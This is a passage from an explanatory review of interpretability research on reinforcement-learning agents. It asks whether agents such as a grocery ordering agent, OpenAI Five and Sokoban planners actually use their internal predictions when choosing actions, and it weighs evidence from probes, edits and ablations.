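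The predictions of waste and stock-outs correspond to penalties in the reward, but the prediction of depletion does not. No prediction covers the other four penalties, so even exact predictions would only partly explain the agent's orders. One missing reason is the delivery limit, which presumably matters for many orders in a store that can't restock everything.

### Three agents with similar scores

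The study compares three agents. The *plain agent* is a deep Q-network, a standard neural network that learns action values, and makes no auxiliary predictions. The *predicting agent* learns both the action values and the three predictions, using shared layers. The *exploring agent* does the same and also uses the predictions to choose some of its orders during training.

All three agents have to explore, which means sometimes placing an order other than the one that currently looks best. The plain and predicting agents pick one of the 14 sizes at random. The exploring agent chooses with equal probability between a random order and the orders with the lowest predicted waste, stock-outs or depletion. *Follow your Nose* (Kalwar, Shelke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced this method for agents that find their way through small grid worlds. After training,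 each agent chooses its actions using only the main action values.

| Average reward in the test periods | 100 products | 220 products | 6,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-target rule | 0.506 | 0.493 | 0.345 |
| Plain agent | 0.723 | 0.649 | 0.573 |
| Predicting agent | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.536 |
| Exploring agent | 0.724 | 0.651 | 0.567 |
| Optimiser that knows future demand | 0.780 | 0.749 | did not finish |

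The fixed-target rule orders enough to cover the forecast and bring each shelf to a set level. The optimiser gives an upper bound that no real agent could be expected to reach.

The three agents scored within 0.005 of each other on 220 products, and the predicting agent did worse than the plain one on 6,000. But the predictions helped the exploring agent learn faster at the start on 100 products, and adapt better when the researchers quadrupled the penalty for waste or raised the threshold for penalising low stock from 0.05 to 0.1.

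The plain agent does not predict waste or stock-outs but scores about as well as the others, so good orders are not evidence that an agent relies on such predictions.

### Orders and predictions side by side

To explain the exploring agent's orders, Kalwar and colleagues drew four heat maps for the 220 products. Each cell covers a range of stock levels and a range of demand. One map contains the average order, and the other three contain the average predictions for the orders that the agent chose. These are the values for shelves up to 10% full and for shelves more than 90% full:

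| Demand | Order, emptiest shelves | Predicted stock-outs | Predicted waste | Order, fullest shelves | Predicted stock-outs | Predicted waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.05 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.17 |
| 0.05–0.10 | 0.093 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.054 | −0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.10–0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.007 | 2.7 |
| 0.15–0.20 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.018 | −0.011 | 0.12 |
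| 0.20–0.25 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.067 | no cases | no cases | no cases |

On the emptiest shelves, the agent responds to rising demand as a manager would hope, by ordering more and predicting more stock-outs and less waste. Kalwar and colleagues point out these patterns, and add that predicted stock-outs fall smoothly as shelves get fuller. They conclude that the chosen actions "can be explained using these GVF predictions", because the predictions concern things a supervisor understands.

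The predictions already take the order into account, so they don't show that the agent orders more because it foresees stock-outs. When it orders 0.23, it still predicts 0.56 stock-outs, although it could have ordered 0.5 or a full shelf. A manager would want to know why it didn't. The agent may have been avoiding waste or keeping within the delivery limits, but the maps contain no predictions for the larger orders or about the limits.

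The agent computed predictions for the larger orders. If the paper had included those for an order of 0.5 in the same states, a reader could have subtracted one set of predictions from the other.

A simpler description also fits these orders, without using predictions of stock-outs or waste. When the shelf is nearly empty, the agent orders about as much as customers are going to buy. Every average order in the column for the emptiest shelves is within 0.02 of the middle of its demand range.

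### Why order for a full shelf?

The agent's orders for the fullest shelves are harder to explain because, judging by its predictions alone, it should order nothing. The agent orders less as shelves fill up, but only to a point. For demand between 0.05 and 0.10, the average order falls from 0.093 on the emptiest shelves to 0.004 on shelves that are 70–80% full, then rises to 0.054 on the fullest. Yet the agent predicts almost no stock-outs on the fullest shelves. For demand between 0.10 and 0.15, it also predicts more waste there than anywhere else on the map, 2.7 full shelves' worth. This peak occurs only at middling demand. At the lowest demand, the agent predicts less waste on the fullest shelves than on slightly emptier ones.

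Kalwar and colleagues noticed the orders for full shelves and attributed them mostly to spikes in demand. Sales varied a lot in the training data and the agent receives only a forecast, so a large enough spike could empty even a well-stocked shelf.

The agent's predictions are hard to reconcile with this explanation. It learned to predict stock-outs from the same sales, including the spikes, and its predictions are lowest for the fullest shelves. A shelf that is more than 90% full also has room for at most another 10%, which would rarely prevent a stock-out during a spike big enough to empty the shelf.

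But predicted stock-outs may be near zero *because* the agent places the order. The prediction for ordering nothing in the same states would show whether this is the reason. If it is also near zero, the agent is not ordering to guard against spikes, or at least not against any that it predicts.

Alternatively, the agent may never have learned to handle full shelves properly. It seems to encounter them rarely in the tests. The map has no cases at all for the highest demand, and predicted waste drops from 2.7 to 0.12 between neighbouring cells, which could happen if they contain only a handful of cases. Theory also suggests a flaw. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordering agents at Amazon, notes that the best policies typically buy fewer units as stock increases. In the maps for 6,000 products, the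 fixed-target rule, which uses the same crude forecast, orders nothing when shelves are more than 70% full.

In those maps, the plain agent's average order for the fullest shelves is as high as 0.29, although at most 0.1 of the shelf is free. The maps evidently show what the agents ordered rather than what fit on the shelf. If the simulator cuts oversized orders down to the free space, many of the 14 order sizes have the same effect on a full shelf, and the agent's choice among them may mean little.

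The most direct test would be to cancel every order for a shelf that is more than 90% full, rerun the 496 test periods, and count the stock-outs and waste. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, ran a similar test on an agent that orders platelets, a blood product that keeps for about five days. A program called a model checker examined every situation the trained policy could reach and calculated an exact probability of 2.9% for running out within 200 steps and 1.1% for filling the storage completely, which risks waste. Gross then replaced the medium-large orders with smaller ones and recalculated. Both probabilities hardly changed, so the blood bank did not depend on the larger orders to stay supplied. This method requires a complete model of the probabilities, but the grocery test could use the store's existing simulator and recorded sales.

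### Lettuce and tinned soup in the same cell

Each cell of the map averages over products with different sizes, weights and shelf lives. For the fullest shelves at the lowest demand, the average order is 0.014 and the average predicted waste is 0.17. If half of these cases were tinned soup and half were lettuce, the agent could produce the same averages by ordering 0.028 of soup on average, with no predicted waste, and no lettuce, with a predicted waste of 0.34. The agent would then appear to order food it expects to be thrown away, even though it never does.

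The average order can mislead in the same way. An average of 0.10 is not one of the 14 order sizes, so the agent cannot have ordered that amount for any decision in that cell. It may have ordered a full shelf one time in ten and nothing the other nine.

Separate maps for products with short and long shelf lives would remove much of this doubt. Shelf life is one of the agent's seven inputs, so the researchers already had the data to draw these maps. A list of individual decisions, each with its predictions, would be better still, because a manager who questions an order is asking about one product on one day.

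### Demand that the agent could not see

The vertical axis of the maps shows what customers actually ordered during the period, but the agent had only the forecast when it placed its order. If customers suddenly want 0.2 of a product that normally sells 0.02, the agent will probably have ordered little. That small order is averaged into the row for high demand, together with orders for products that always sell 0.2, for which the agent had good reason to order a lot.

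The description "the agent orders more when demand is high" is therefore true only to the extent that the forecast follows demand, and high demand itself cannot have been the agent's reason. The simple description of the orders for the emptiest shelves is also weaker, because it would have to refer to expected sales. Redrawing the maps with the forecast on the vertical axis would correct both descriptions.

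A stronger test is to hold the other inputs fixed, raise the forecast step by step, and record the order and the predictions at each step. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes this kind of probing for an agent that controls an industrial compressed-air system. The researchers designed states by hand instead of relying on those in the test data. In the store, such a test would show how strongly the forecast affects the order and the predicted stock-outs. It would not show whether the predicted stock-outs affect the order, which takes a different kind of experiment.

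### Predictions that cannot be right

The stock-out signal is always 0 or 1, so its discounted sum cannot be negative, yet all four average predictions for the fullest shelves are below zero. This is probably because nothing in an ordinary network's output layer prevents negative numbers. An error of 0.011 is tiny beside a prediction of 0.56, but many predictions for well-stocked shelves are between 0.001 and 0.015, too small to compare usefully with each other given errors of this size.

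The predicted waste of 2.7 is a bigger problem. According to *Follow your Nose*, the group's predictions are learned "with respect to their own greedy policies". The waste prediction therefore assumes that, from the next period on, the agent places whichever orders waste the least. If it stopped ordering, no more could spoil than is already on the shelf, which is at most 1. A prediction of 2.7 is almost three times that limit, so it is too high unless the training used some other policy.

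The depletion predictions are the strangest. For the lowest demand, from the emptiest shelves to the fullest, they are

0.42, 0.38, 0.27, 0.14, 0.039, 0.089, 0.20, 0.31, 0.42, 0.55.

The fifth value is for shelves that are 40–50% full, where the agent orders almost nothing. At least half of such a shelf is empty, so the first signal in the sum should already be about 0.5, but the prediction is 0.039. Multiplying all the values by 1 − γ could make them this small, but it could not explain why the fullest shelves have the highest predicted depletion. Kalwar and colleagues again suggest demand spikes that might cause stock-outs, although the predicted stock-outs for the same shelves are zero.

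The values in the row look much more like the shelf's distance above or below a level just under half full than like its empty share. The fixed-target rule's orders in the maps for 6,000 products imply that it aims for roughly the same level. The agent may have learned from a different signal than the one in the printed formula. The training code would show whether this is right. A manager who trusted the printed definition would take a prediction of 0.55 for a nearly full shelf to mean that the shelf was about to become half empty.

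The obvious way to check the waste and stock-out predictions is to run the target policy in the simulator, total each quantity using the same discounts, and compare the totals with the predictions.

### Two agents that both predict waste

On the 6,000 products, the exploring agent places smaller orders than the other two. In the maps, its average order is smaller than the predicting agent's in 46 of the 50 cells. For example, when shelves are 80–90% full and demand is between 0.15 and 0.20, the exploring agent's average order is 0.027 and the predicting agent's is 0.13. Kalwar and colleagues explain that the exploring agent has learned to predict waste, which grows with the amount in stock, and therefore tries to keep its stock low.

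The predicting agent also learned to predict waste from the same signal, but its orders are not consistently smaller than the plain agent's. Learning to predict waste is evidently not enough to make an agent order less.

The researchers saw this difficulty and suggest that the predicting agent may have learned its predictions less well because it learned from the main policy's orders, never from an attempt to reduce waste. *Follow your Nose* offers some indirect support from a different task, a grid world with a locked door. Adding predictions to an agent that didn't explore with them brought little or no improvement, and that paper's researchers suspected that the predictions had diverged, meaning that their errors had grown. But they inferred this from the agent's reward and didn't measure the predictions.

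The exploring agent may also order less because it had different experiences in training. A quarter of its exploratory orders were those with the lowest predicted waste. These are probably small, so the agent may have learned more accurate action values for small orders. But half of its exploratory orders were meant to minimise stock-outs or depletion, and those are probably large. It isn't obvious whether this exploration would make the main policy order more or less.

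The heat maps show predictions only for the exploring agent and the 220 products, but the claim about smaller orders is based on the 6,000. Two further tests would help decide between the explanations. The first would compare both agents' waste predictions for the same states and orders with the waste that followed. If the predicting agent is just as accurate as the exploring agent, its predictions cannot explain the difference between the two agents. The second would train a new agent that explores in the same way but learns its predictions in a separate network, so that learning them cannot change the layers that determine its orders. If this agent also places small orders, they result from the exploration, and "it orders less because it has learned to predict waste" is at best a very indirect explanation.

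The smaller orders did not earn the exploring agent a higher reward than the plain agent, incidentally.

### Energy, water and other ordering agents

Unlike the grocery maps, an energy study from the Japanese company Hitachi lets a user compare the agent's plan with an alternative. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, by Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, explains an agent that decides where to place resources before a power outage. The user sorts the possible next states into groups, and an additional network for each group estimates the action value of a plan if the next state is in that group. Each network learns only from stored experiences that ended in its group, and it uses the agent's own estimate for everything that happens afterwards, which keeps its estimates close to the agent's action values. The user can then propose another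 plan and see in which groups the agent's plan has the higher value. The networks don't estimate how likely each outcome is, so Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest displaying the probabilities as well.

Other researchers explain an agent's actions by its inputs. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) trains small decision trees to imitate an agent that charges and discharges a battery. One rule is to discharge when the battery is more than 90% full, and others use electricity prices and short-term price forecasts. The agent performs better than the trees, so the rules leave out something that affects performance. The earlier explainable inventory agents that Gross lists also relate orders to inputs, through if-then rules, scores for each input, or networks in which every input contributes separately.

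The large retailers have tried to make the policy itself easier to follow. Maggiar and colleagues found that their agents had learned many of the known properties of optimal ordering without being given them, and then built some of these properties into the network. *DeepStock* (2026) describes the agent that Alibaba has used since at least October 2025 to restock all the products it sells directly to consumers. Standard methods had produced orders that were hard to interpret, so its designers steered the agent towards the classic inventory-theory rule of ordering enough to bring stock up to a target level. A manager can compare that target with the stock on hand without any prediction of stock-outs.

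Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, trained general value functions to predict sensor readings at a Canadian drinking-water plant from a stream of 480 values per second. Unlike the grocery study, they measured the errors of their predictions. The general value functions were more accurate than conventional forecasts, which predict a reading a fixed number of steps ahead, and they improved when they kept learning while the plant was running. However, human operators and fixed schedules control the plant, so there is no agent yet whose choices these predictions could explain.

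## Does the agent use the prediction when it acts?

Low stock can raise both the predicted stock-outs and the order, even if the prediction has no effect on the order. The stock level is then a *common cause* of the two. Watching the agent for longer doesn't show whether it uses the prediction, because a common cause makes the prediction and the order move together every day.

To find out whether an agent uses its prediction, it helps to change the prediction, keep the stock level fixed, and see whether the order changes. This experiment is unnecessary for agents whose architecture already shows whether they use the prediction.

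### What the wiring settles

| How the prediction connects to the policy | Can the predicted number affect the current action? | Can learning the prediction have changed the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | No | No |
| Head whose errors train the shared layers | No | Yes |
| Head behind a stop-gradient | No | No |
| Input to the policy | Yes, unless the policy ignores it | Yes |
| Sole input to the action values | Yes | Yes |

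After training, a manager could delete a separate predictor or either kind of head and the agent would keep placing the same orders, because the policy doesn't use the predicted number. This is true of the trained grocery agents of Kalwar and colleagues.

A head whose errors trained the shared layers may still have changed the policy during training. Training to predict waste could have made those layers represent shelf life more precisely, and the policy could then have used that information. This helps explain how the policy developed, but not why the agent ordered 40 cartons this morning instead of 20.

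A policy that takes predictions as inputs, like the one in the driving system of Graves and colleagues, can use them, but training may have left them with little or no effect on its actions. Only an agent that computes its action values from predictions alone, like that of Lin and colleagues, has to use them when it acts.

The prediction head and the policy both use the agent's internal state, the head to predict 0.6 stock-outs and the policy to choose the order. The policy never receives the 0.6, but it may depend on the same features that led the head to predict it. If so, "it ordered 40 because it expected to run out" would be close to the truth. The architecture alone doesn't show whether the policy depends on those features.

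### Forecasts from the memory of a Dota agent

OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, had several heads of this kind. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base in games that last around 45 minutes. A copy of the same network controls each hero on the agent's team and updates its own memory 7.5 times a second.

OpenAI Five's engineers couldn't tell from a hero's moves whether it planned to destroy a tower or was just doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. They therefore attached heads to the agent's memory to predict the winner, the hero's final wealth rank in its team, and which enemy buildings it would soon help destroy. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) also describes heads that predict kills, deaths and the places a hero would reach.

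A tower that falls a minute from now is usually outside the short segment of play on which the agent is training, so the heads learned to predict such events from their own later estimates, as the win head did. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the tower falls on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label for each step is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

If the tower falls within the segment, the label is 1 just before the fall and slightly smaller at each earlier step. If the segment ends first, the labels are discounted back from the head's estimate at the last step. If that estimate is 0.6, the label ten seconds (75 steps) earlier is 0.6 × γ<sup>75</sup>, or 0.55. Because of the discount, even a tower certain to fall in 60 seconds gets a label of only 0.61.

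Raiman and colleagues tested the heads on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. The more the agent had trained, the earlier the heads could predict that a building would fall. In the first game against the champions, the heads predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to attack. By then, the heads also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which followed 29 seconds later. Raiman and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

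The predictions also changed as the game changed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two heroes whose predictions of destroying a tower rose as they began attacking it, then fell back to zero after enemy heroes chased them away. In another scene, from Raiman and colleagues, the death head predicted that a hero with enemies close behind it would die. The prediction fell as the hero fled and narrowly escaped.

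The arrival of enemy heroes would cause both the retreat and the fall in the building prediction, whether or not the agent acts on anything like that prediction. Yet a viewer will easily take these predictions as reasons, and conclude that the heroes gave up because they no longer expected to destroy the tower, or that the hero ran because it expected to die. The label for the building prediction records whether the hero helped to destroy the tower, not whether it was trying to, so the prediction isn't quite a plan. It should fall when a hero gives up, and also when a hero fights on with no chance of success.

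The heads show that the memory holds information about future events. It is less clear how much the memory adds to the current observations. The agent receives about 16,000 values at each step, including the position and health of every visible unit, and an experienced spectator could foresee many attacks from those. A head trained on the observations alone would measure how much the memory adds, but Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. The agent may also use some of the information to choose its current move. A hero walking towards a tower needs to know where the tower is, and a head can use that location to predict an attack. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises the same ambiguity about language models that write stories.

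The agent did not use the predicted numbers to choose the heroes' actions. In a note on computation, the OpenAI paper describes heads such as the win prediction as "not necessary for gameplay or training". The heads also can't have had much influence on what the agent learned, because of the stop-gradients and the win head's very small gradient.

Two of the predictions did affect other decisions. A hand-written script used the predicted wealth rank to decide which heroes should buy items that the whole team shares. Before a game, a drafting program chose the heroes by predicted win probability. It had a prediction for each of the 4,900,896 ways to form two teams from 17 heroes, and at each turn it picked the hero that gave the highest win probability, assuming that the opponents would also choose optimally. "It picked this hero because that gave the highest win probability against the best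 replies" is a faithful explanation of the pick, since the program used no other criterion. During the game, the agent did not use the same head's output to choose any hero's next move.

### Does knowing the plan help to predict the action?

If an agent acts on its expectations, knowing them should help someone predict its actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable.

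They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted an answer as correct only if all five were right. One of their agents was MuZero, which searches through imagined futures before each move. Given only the current board and action, the network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40% of the time. When it also received MuZero's plan, the imagined course its search visited most, it was right 87% of the time.

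We know from MuZero's design that it acts on its plans, since it takes the action that its search visited most. The rise from 40% to 87% would not have shown this, as a counterexample in Chung and colleagues' own results shows. For two agents that don't search, they ran the policy for five steps in a learned simulator and gave the outcome to the predicting network. This worked even better than MuZero's plans had, although neither agent used the simulated run to choose its actions.

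(The plans had an advantage when the learned model of the game was poor. Accuracy generally dropped less for agents with explicit plans than for simulated runs. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent can still plan with a poor model, whereas a simulated agent may meet strange boards that it never saw in training and behave differently.)

One of the agents without a search was a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It still plays as if it planned ahead, and it solves more levels with extra time before its first move. Access to the DRC's internal state improved the predictions moderately. Either that state contains a plan, or it just describes the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Chung and colleagues didn't try to find out which.

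### Changing the plan inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in a DRC agent by altering what looked like its plan and observing what it did. The equivalent in the shop would be to find the pattern in the agent's internal state that raises predicted stock-outs, strengthen it, and see whether the agent orders more.

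The agent has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that take the internal state of a finished network as input. Like a head behind a stop-gradient, a probe is trained without changing the network it reads from. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

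These probes did far better than classifiers that received only the board, a comparison the Dota study lacked. The predictions, when drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predicted routes came to match the agent's later moves more closely when it had to stand still for five steps before playing.

A probe has a list of 32 weights, *w*, for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding those weights to the 32 numbers *g* that the agent stores for a square makes the probe more confident of that answer:

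$$g' = g + w$$

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the right direction to a square at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in another 200 they were for pushing a box. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

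| Layer edited | Walking route, probe weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, but their success rates varied widely. In the walking levels, the standard deviation across the five sets of random weights was more than 30 percentage points. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route can keep the agent off it. The 56.2% for box routes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but disturbance alone can't explain the 98.8% or the 80.6%.

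In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan that followed the long route after the edit. The agent had apparently planned around the change rather than just being pushed into one odd move. Together with the success rates, this is good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes decode.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test of a similar agent, using difficult levels from a standard collection and a more precise edit that could alter any step of a plan. The accuracy in this table is an F1 score, which has a maximum of 100.

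| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts an edit as successful if any of the possible alternatives works. This is arguably fairer for boxes, because many failed edits would have pushed a box into a dead end.

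Edits to the agent's own direction worked more than 90% of the time in the handmade levels but only 7.1% of the time here. The two groups studied different agents and edited them differently, but a later paper suggests another reason. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the individual parts of the internal state that hold the plan, so they could edit those parts without a probe. They also found that the parts for the agent's movement affect its action only when it isn't pushing a box. In the handmade walking levels, the agent was walking to the boxes, not pushing them. In ordinary play it pushes boxes much of the time, and the plan for the boxes then determines where it goes.

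The same prediction can be a reason for the agent's move at one moment and irrelevant a few steps later. Researchers would need to check an explanation such as "it went left because it planned to walk around the wall" in the kind of situation it describes.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe can decode the next box from the network, but this information seems to have little effect on the agent's actions. The probe is slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, yet editing the answer changed the action as intended in only about one case in eighteen. The next box may follow from the planned routes, so the network can represent it without using it to choose actions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, mentions another possibility, that a network may still hold "leftover" information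 from earlier processing.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counts the objects in an image. The network divides the image into patches and keeps an internal state for each, plus one for the whole image, which it uses for the answer. Huang and Chang transplanted the state of a patch from an image with two objects into the same patch of an image with one. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count from an object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but transplanting the patch's state had no effect on the answer, so the count in that patch seems to be left over. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but the transplant changed the answer from one to two.

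Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the count moves from the patches to the state for the whole image, after which the copies in the patches no longer matter. If so, a prediction head attached to the patches in the final layers would be accurate but would have nothing to do with the network's answer. A poor prediction from the middle layers also wouldn't show that those layers were unimportant.

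Even a probe that detects something the network uses may depend mostly on other things. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's internal state into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

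The example closest to an agent with action values comes from *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), in which three fairly small language models navigated a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. For each possible move, the researchers calculated the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map the model had seen so far, and trained a probe to predict this distance from the model's internal state.

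In 34.2% to 58.3% of the situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move when the probe ranked a worse one first in at most 1.8%. Showing the probe's predictions next to the model's moves would have been baffling, because the model often didn't play the move that the probe ranked best from the model's own internal state.

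The model had probably computed much of the distance information itself. The probe may have worked out some distances from the map, which the model's internal state also contains, since it trained on the correct answers. But it also did well where a known obstacle forced a detour and simple distance was misleading. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it is unlikely to have found the detours from the map alone.

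Luo and colleagues then edited the model's internal state. Pushing it in the direction that the probe uses to rank moves had little consistent effect on the model's choices. For another edit, they compared the internal state on pairs of grids that differed in one cell, blocked in one and free in the other, and learned how the state changes when the distances change. Adding that learned change in the later layers shifted the model towards better moves. When they used the probe to pick a move and this edit to steer the model towards it, the smallest model reached the goal in 30% of test grids instead of 14%. The other two models improved from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%.

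This makes failed edits hard to interpret. If Luo and colleagues had tried only the probe's direction, they might have concluded that information about the value of moves could not affect the agent's choice. In Sokoban, too, the edits to the next box may have failed because they were poorly targeted. Taufeeque and colleagues report that after some of their edits, the internal state still held contradictory information about other squares. A successful edit is good evidence that the agent uses the prediction, provided that random edits of the same size don't work, but a failed edit is only weak evidence against it.

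### Changing a forecast that the policy receives

The test is much easier when the prediction is an input to the policy, because nobody has to find it inside the network. The manager can change the predicted stock-outs from 0.2 to 0.6, keep the stock level and all other inputs fixed, and see what the agent orders. *SAGE* (2025) describes such a test on a block-sorting robot whose policy receives camera images and an estimate of the task's current stage. The researchers replaced the estimate with a random series of zeros and ones, where 0 should make the robot grasp a red block and 1 a blue one. The images did not show which colour to grasp, so the robot could follow the series only by using the estimate. The paper concludes that the estimate has a decisive effect on the robot's actions.

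The same question applies to demand forecasts and other estimates that an agent receives from outside. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, studied agents that control mobile networks, for instance by choosing the picture quality of a video stream. Some of these agents receive a forecast of the available bandwidth for the next four time steps. Jabbari and colleagues built SIA to determine, while such agents are running, whether they "truly use forecasts" or rely mostly on current measurements.

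SIA turns each measurement into a short description, such as "throughput has risen, is high, and will drop", and counts how often the agent has taken each action under each description. The *influence score* of measurement *k* is

$$IS_k = D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\varnothing) \times \delta.$$

Here *P<sub>k</sub>* is the distribution of the agent's past actions under the current description of measurement *k*, and *P<sub>∅</sub>* is the average of these distributions over all measurements. *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how much the two differ. The factor δ is largest when the agent has just taken the action that is most common under this description. A measurement therefore scores high if the agent usually does something distinctive under its current description and has just done it again.

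The score takes less than a millisecond to compute because it uses only stored counts. For the same reason, it can't distinguish an agent that uses the forecast from one whose actions only share a cause with it. The bandwidth forecast is based on past bandwidth, and the agent also observes recent network conditions. Suppose an agent ignores the forecast and lowers the picture quality whenever the connection has been getting worse. Forecasts of a drop will mostly come at the same times, so the counts will link them to low quality and the forecast will seem influential. Jabbari and colleagues describe the agent's responses to changes in the score as a causal chain, but the score doesn't establish causation.

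Better evidence comes from comparing a video agent that received forecasts with one that did not. The agent with forecasts earned 1.7% more reward and spent 11% of its time at the highest picture quality, compared with under 3% for the other. The forecasts evidently affected the policy the agent learned, but the comparison can't show whether a forecast influenced a particular decision.

SIA also led Jabbari and colleagues to a likely design fault. The agent received eight values for bandwidth and eight for throughput. The last four bandwidth values were forecasts, but none of the throughput values were. The bandwidth values most closely associated with the agent's actions were the forecasts for the next two steps. The throughput value most closely associated with them was from two steps in the past, instead of the current one. Jabbari and colleagues think the agent had learned which positions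 in the list mattered and applied this to both lists, although the positions stood for different times.

They gave a new agent lists with the same layout for every measurement, and its average picture quality (measured as bitrate) was 9% higher than that of the agent without forecasts. The older agent with forecasts had improved by only 1.8%. But the new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay, and a different model produced them, so the layout may not account for the whole improvement.

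A direct test would replace the forecast at each step with one from another moment in the recordings, keep the current measurements, and count how often the agent chooses a different picture quality. If the choice hardly ever changes, the agent isn't using the forecast, even if the forecast has a high influence score. If the choice often changes, the tester still has to check whether the new combinations are realistic. A forecast of a sudden collapse paired with a steady connection may be unlike anything in training, and the agent's response to it may reveal little about how it normally acts. Swapping forecasts only between moments with similar measurements would reduce this problem.

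### Taking the information away

Researchers can also remove the information behind a prediction from the agent's internal state and see whether the agent gets worse. Deleting only the prediction head isn't enough, because the information the head used is still in the internal state.

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues did this to the Sokoban agent. They had identified 59 parts of the internal state that hold planned routes and 37 that do not. Before each update, they set the stored values of one group to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes whatever those parts had carried over from earlier steps but leaves the network with fairly normal values. The proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they reset the parts with routes and by 10.5% when they reset the others. To compare groups of equal size, they also reset a random 37 of the parts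 with routes, and the proportion still fell by 41.3%.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that must find their way to a goal. An agent given the memory of another agent that had already learned the surroundings typically needed about 50 steps, compared with about 250 without that memory. Randomising the part of the memory most closely related to the task raised the number back to about 250, while the rest of the memory did not matter.

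Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021 to check probes of language models. They delete the directions in a model's internal state from which a probe can decode a property, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much the property mattered to the task.

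A removal test can miss information that the agent uses if the same information is available elsewhere. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that do household tasks using a written record of the situation. The researchers hid one kind of entry at a time. In a task to clean an object and put it away, hiding the entries that recorded which objects were clean reduced the success rate from 0.73 to 0.04, because the agent found the object but then kept cleaning it until time ran out. An agent could hardly succeed without knowing its goal, but hiding the goal had no measurable effect because the instructions also stated it.

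An ordering agent could easily produce the same false negative. If its policy receives predicted stock-outs together with the stock level and the demand forecast, it may have learned to respond to all three. Removing the prediction might change few orders, because the agent would still order a lot when stock is low and the forecast is high. Raising the prediction when stock is high and the forecast is low would be more informative, because the other inputs would then favour a small order.

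## Can an agent be built so that its choices must follow from its predictions?

An agent that has nothing but its predictions to choose by needs no experiment to show that it uses them. Lin and colleagues designed their agent, which they call an *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model, to compute its action values from predictions alone. (Reward decomposition is the simplest case, in which the predicted outcomes are the parts of the reward and the agent just adds them up.)

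### From named outcomes to action values

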